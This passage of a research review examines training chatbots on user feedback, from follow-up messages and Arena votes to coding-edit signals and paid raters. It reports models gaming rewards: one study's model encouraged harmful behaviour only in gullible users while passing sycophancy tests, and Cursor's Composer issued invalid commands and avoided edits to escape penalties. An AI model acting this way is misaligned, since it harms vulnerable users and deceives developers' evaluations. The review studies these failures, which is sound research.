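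Not every user would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users responding this way. Those users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged harmful behavior in these users but gave the other 98% appropriate advice. The researchers report that it still learned to do this when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. The model scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the change.

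Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?").

The researchers designed the users' reactions, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice. But it does show that a developer can't rely on sensible users' ratings to outweigh the rest, because a model that can recognize the other 2% can treat them differently and earn high ratings from both groups.

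### Learning from what users write next

A follow-up message such as "Could you add some numbers?" can contain more information than a click because it shows what the response was missing. Two recent projects extracted this kind of feedback from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT.

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% contained no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found feedback in about 36% of follow-ups, if its figures exclude opening requests. It counted as feedback any message that refined or clarified the original request, which probably explains most of the difference. But a user who adds a detail may be unhappy with the answer or may just have thought of something else.

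Jin and colleagues used these messages to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. In the first, the model rewrote a response using the user's follow-up and was then trained with DPO to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, an AI model summarized what each user seemed to like from past conversations, and a reward model used this summary to pick the best and worst of 64 new responses. The researchers tested the trained models on later conversations from 100 users, with OpenAI's o3 judging how each user would compare the new response with ChatGPT's original.

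| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's response |
|---|---:|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's follow-up | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's follow-up | 52.0% |
| Best and worst responses chosen without a user summary | 47.9% |
| Best and worst responses chosen with a user summary | 51.3% |

User information helped in both cases, but most of the improvement came without it. Rewriting responses without the follow-up gained 13.8 points, and adding the follow-up gained another 5.7. The users had been replying to ChatGPT, but the researchers replaced its answers with new ones from Llama, so some complaints may not have matched the text the model rewrote.

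Ten people also compared the trained models with the original Llama and preferred the trained models more than 70% of the time. These ten stood in for the WildChat users, so even this test relied on outside raters.

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model instead. They sorted follow-ups by how satisfied the user seemed, from outright rejection to clear praise, and dropped the ambiguous ones, leaving about 186,000 responses scored from 1 to 4. Their 8-billion-parameter model beat about seven existing reward models, trained mainly on comparisons, on a test that pairs accurate answers with misleadingly polished ones (69.7%, against 62.8% for the next best). It was slightly worse than the best of them at predicting people's choices (62.5% against 64.6%). They also used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the result on six benchmarks, none of which involved asking users whether they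 were better off. The average score rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when an existing reward model was used.

Both projects had to filter users' complaints. Jin and colleagues gained 23.4 points with quality filtering, which relied partly on an existing reward model, but only 2.5 without it. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 of 186,000 labels in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. Without this correction, their smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 90% to 29% in favoring refusals of sensitive requests, but rose from 72% to 97% in favoring helpful answers to harmless requests. These few labels therefore had a large effect in both directions, and correcting them seems to have made the reward model favor refusals too strongly.

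### When thanks follow a failure

Users may also thank a model that has failed. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) studied how this affects a model that trains every night on its own work. Small Qwen3 models performed tasks for simulated users by day, and a judge selected the attempts to learn from. The study included 127 runs, some lasting a simulated year.

In the first setting, the model shopped online and the user knew whether the purchase was right. When the model was judged by the true outcome, its score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose at first and then fell. Kongsilp then trained a separate model to judge each attempt from only the user's request and reaction. An early version, trained on Peng and colleagues' labels, read "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as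 full praise. With a later version, three of five runs collapsed after the first night, when the model had learned from one to three polite messages like this.

A third version first checked whether the reaction contained a clear verdict, and ignored it if not. It misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though nearly all their lessons were correct. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The model was learning from only about two attempts a day, but other runs with even fewer had kept their gains for two weeks.

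Reading reactions correctly was not enough in the second setting, customer service. The simulated customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether the agent had made the right change, so they sincerely thanked it for work it had done wrong. As a result, 80% of the conversations the model learned from were failures. The larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4% in a month. Some of that drop had another cause, because the success rate of models that learned only from real successes also fell, to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance, but the 80% figure doesn't depend on that comparison.

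### Training on what users do with code

Programmers are in a better position because they can run the code, and what they do with it leaves a record. The software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on this behavior. As Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the company deploys a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it and releases the new version. Each cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback is almost entirely on-policy. In one A/B test, reported without margins of error, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

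Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor calculated rewards. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task, which kept the failure from counting against it. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures, and the second by changing the reward after noticing that the model was making fewer edits.

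Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users who need working code will complain. This is reasonable for faults that users notice. But a security hole can stay in a program for years without anyone complaining, and Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

Cursor reports that an autocomplete model trained on users' responses made 21% fewer suggestions, and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with fewer interruptions. This is a real benefit, but smaller than the 28% might suggest.

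### Who votes on Arena

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is the best-known public source of side-by-side choices. Visitors type a prompt, read responses from two unnamed models and vote for one, a tie or "both are bad". By January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), more than 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total of more than three million votes, which Arena turns into ratings using methods such as Bradley-Terry.

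*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's data comes only from people who chose to visit the site and then chose to vote, so these voters are not a representative sample of chatbot users. The votes are also anonymous, so researchers can't correct for having too many young people or too many programmers. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) could group voters only by the language of their prompts. The paper on *compar:IA*, the French government's similar site, reports that its users tend to be people already interested in AI, and that people on such sites may write short prompts to test the models instead of bringing real tasks. When someone asks for a poem only to see which model writes a better one, the request has little context for them to know.

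Voters' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. Among 14 pairs that were compared often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase for every pair. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote, presumably because they had already used better models elsewhere. The researchers used labels for language, topic and difficulty to check whether harder prompts could explain this, but they didn't have the prompts themselves.

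When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model just as often at the end of the period as at the start. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings when combining feedback from different years. A thumbs-down in 2024 may have meant only that the response fell short of what people had come to expect.

### Consent and privacy

OpenAI told Playground users that it might train on their prompts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that Arena's visitors must accept terms that let it release their conversations. Such terms allow a developer to use a conversation but don't provide the later information that would show whether the model's advice worked.

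Privacy is the main limit on this information. Sharma and colleagues could analyze only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't check whether a user who had accepted a false belief came to regret it in a later chat. Jin and colleagues need a long history of each person's conversations to produce their user summaries, and they leave a privacy-preserving version to future work. Arena's public voting log omits the text of conversations and identifies voters by a code derived from their network address. Chen and colleagues used this code to follow voters over time, though people who share a connection may look like one voter.

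Kongsilp's approach avoids some of these problems because a small model can train on the user's device, so the conversations never have to leave it. But if the model then learns to behave badly, the developer can't inspect the conversations that caused it.

Ethical concerns also limit experiments on user feedback. Williams and colleagues used simulated users partly because, they note, repeatedly releasing models trained to please vulnerable people would be hard to justify. The most alarming findings about user feedback therefore come from simulations, and developers are unlikely to confirm them with a deliberate test on real people.

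### Paid raters as a counterweight

Paid raters can judge responses that users ignore. At Meta, more than 99% of responses received no heart from users. Paid raters can also approve a correct refusal that annoyed the person who received it. Williams and colleagues add that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can't learn to treat a gullible rater differently from a skeptical one, though it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. This protection is weaker when raters chat with the model themselves, as they did at Anthropic in 2022, because the conversation reveals something about them.

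How developers combine the two sources matters. Meta gave each reward a fixed weight, so a large gain in hearts could make up for a loss in helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. The model would then earn a reward for saying goodbye when the user was leaving, but not when the user had just asked a question.

Raters' judgments won't prevent every response that pleases users but harms them. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the response more likely to distort a user's beliefs or decisions. Hosking and colleagues found that raters also miss errors in confident answers. Raters would probably be more useful if developers sent them a sample of the conversations that users had liked and asked specific questions, such as whether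 the model had agreed with a claim it couldn't check.

Users and experts may also disagree because neither response is good enough. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a child's diarrhea and a headache. One chatbot followed medical guidelines, and the other offered familiar but unnecessary treatments, such as antibiotics for the cold. Fifty-four percent of participants mostly chose the unnecessary treatments, but that small majority could be due to chance. Some thought being told to rest wasn't real medical help.

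The researchers then showed another 100 people the same guideline advice with a short explanation, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds, and 85% of them chose the guideline advice most of the time. The participants were judging imaginary patients, so people who are actually ill might choose differently. But a developer who had collected only the first set of choices would have had to side with either the doctors or the users, even though adding a sentence of explanation could satisfy most people in both groups.
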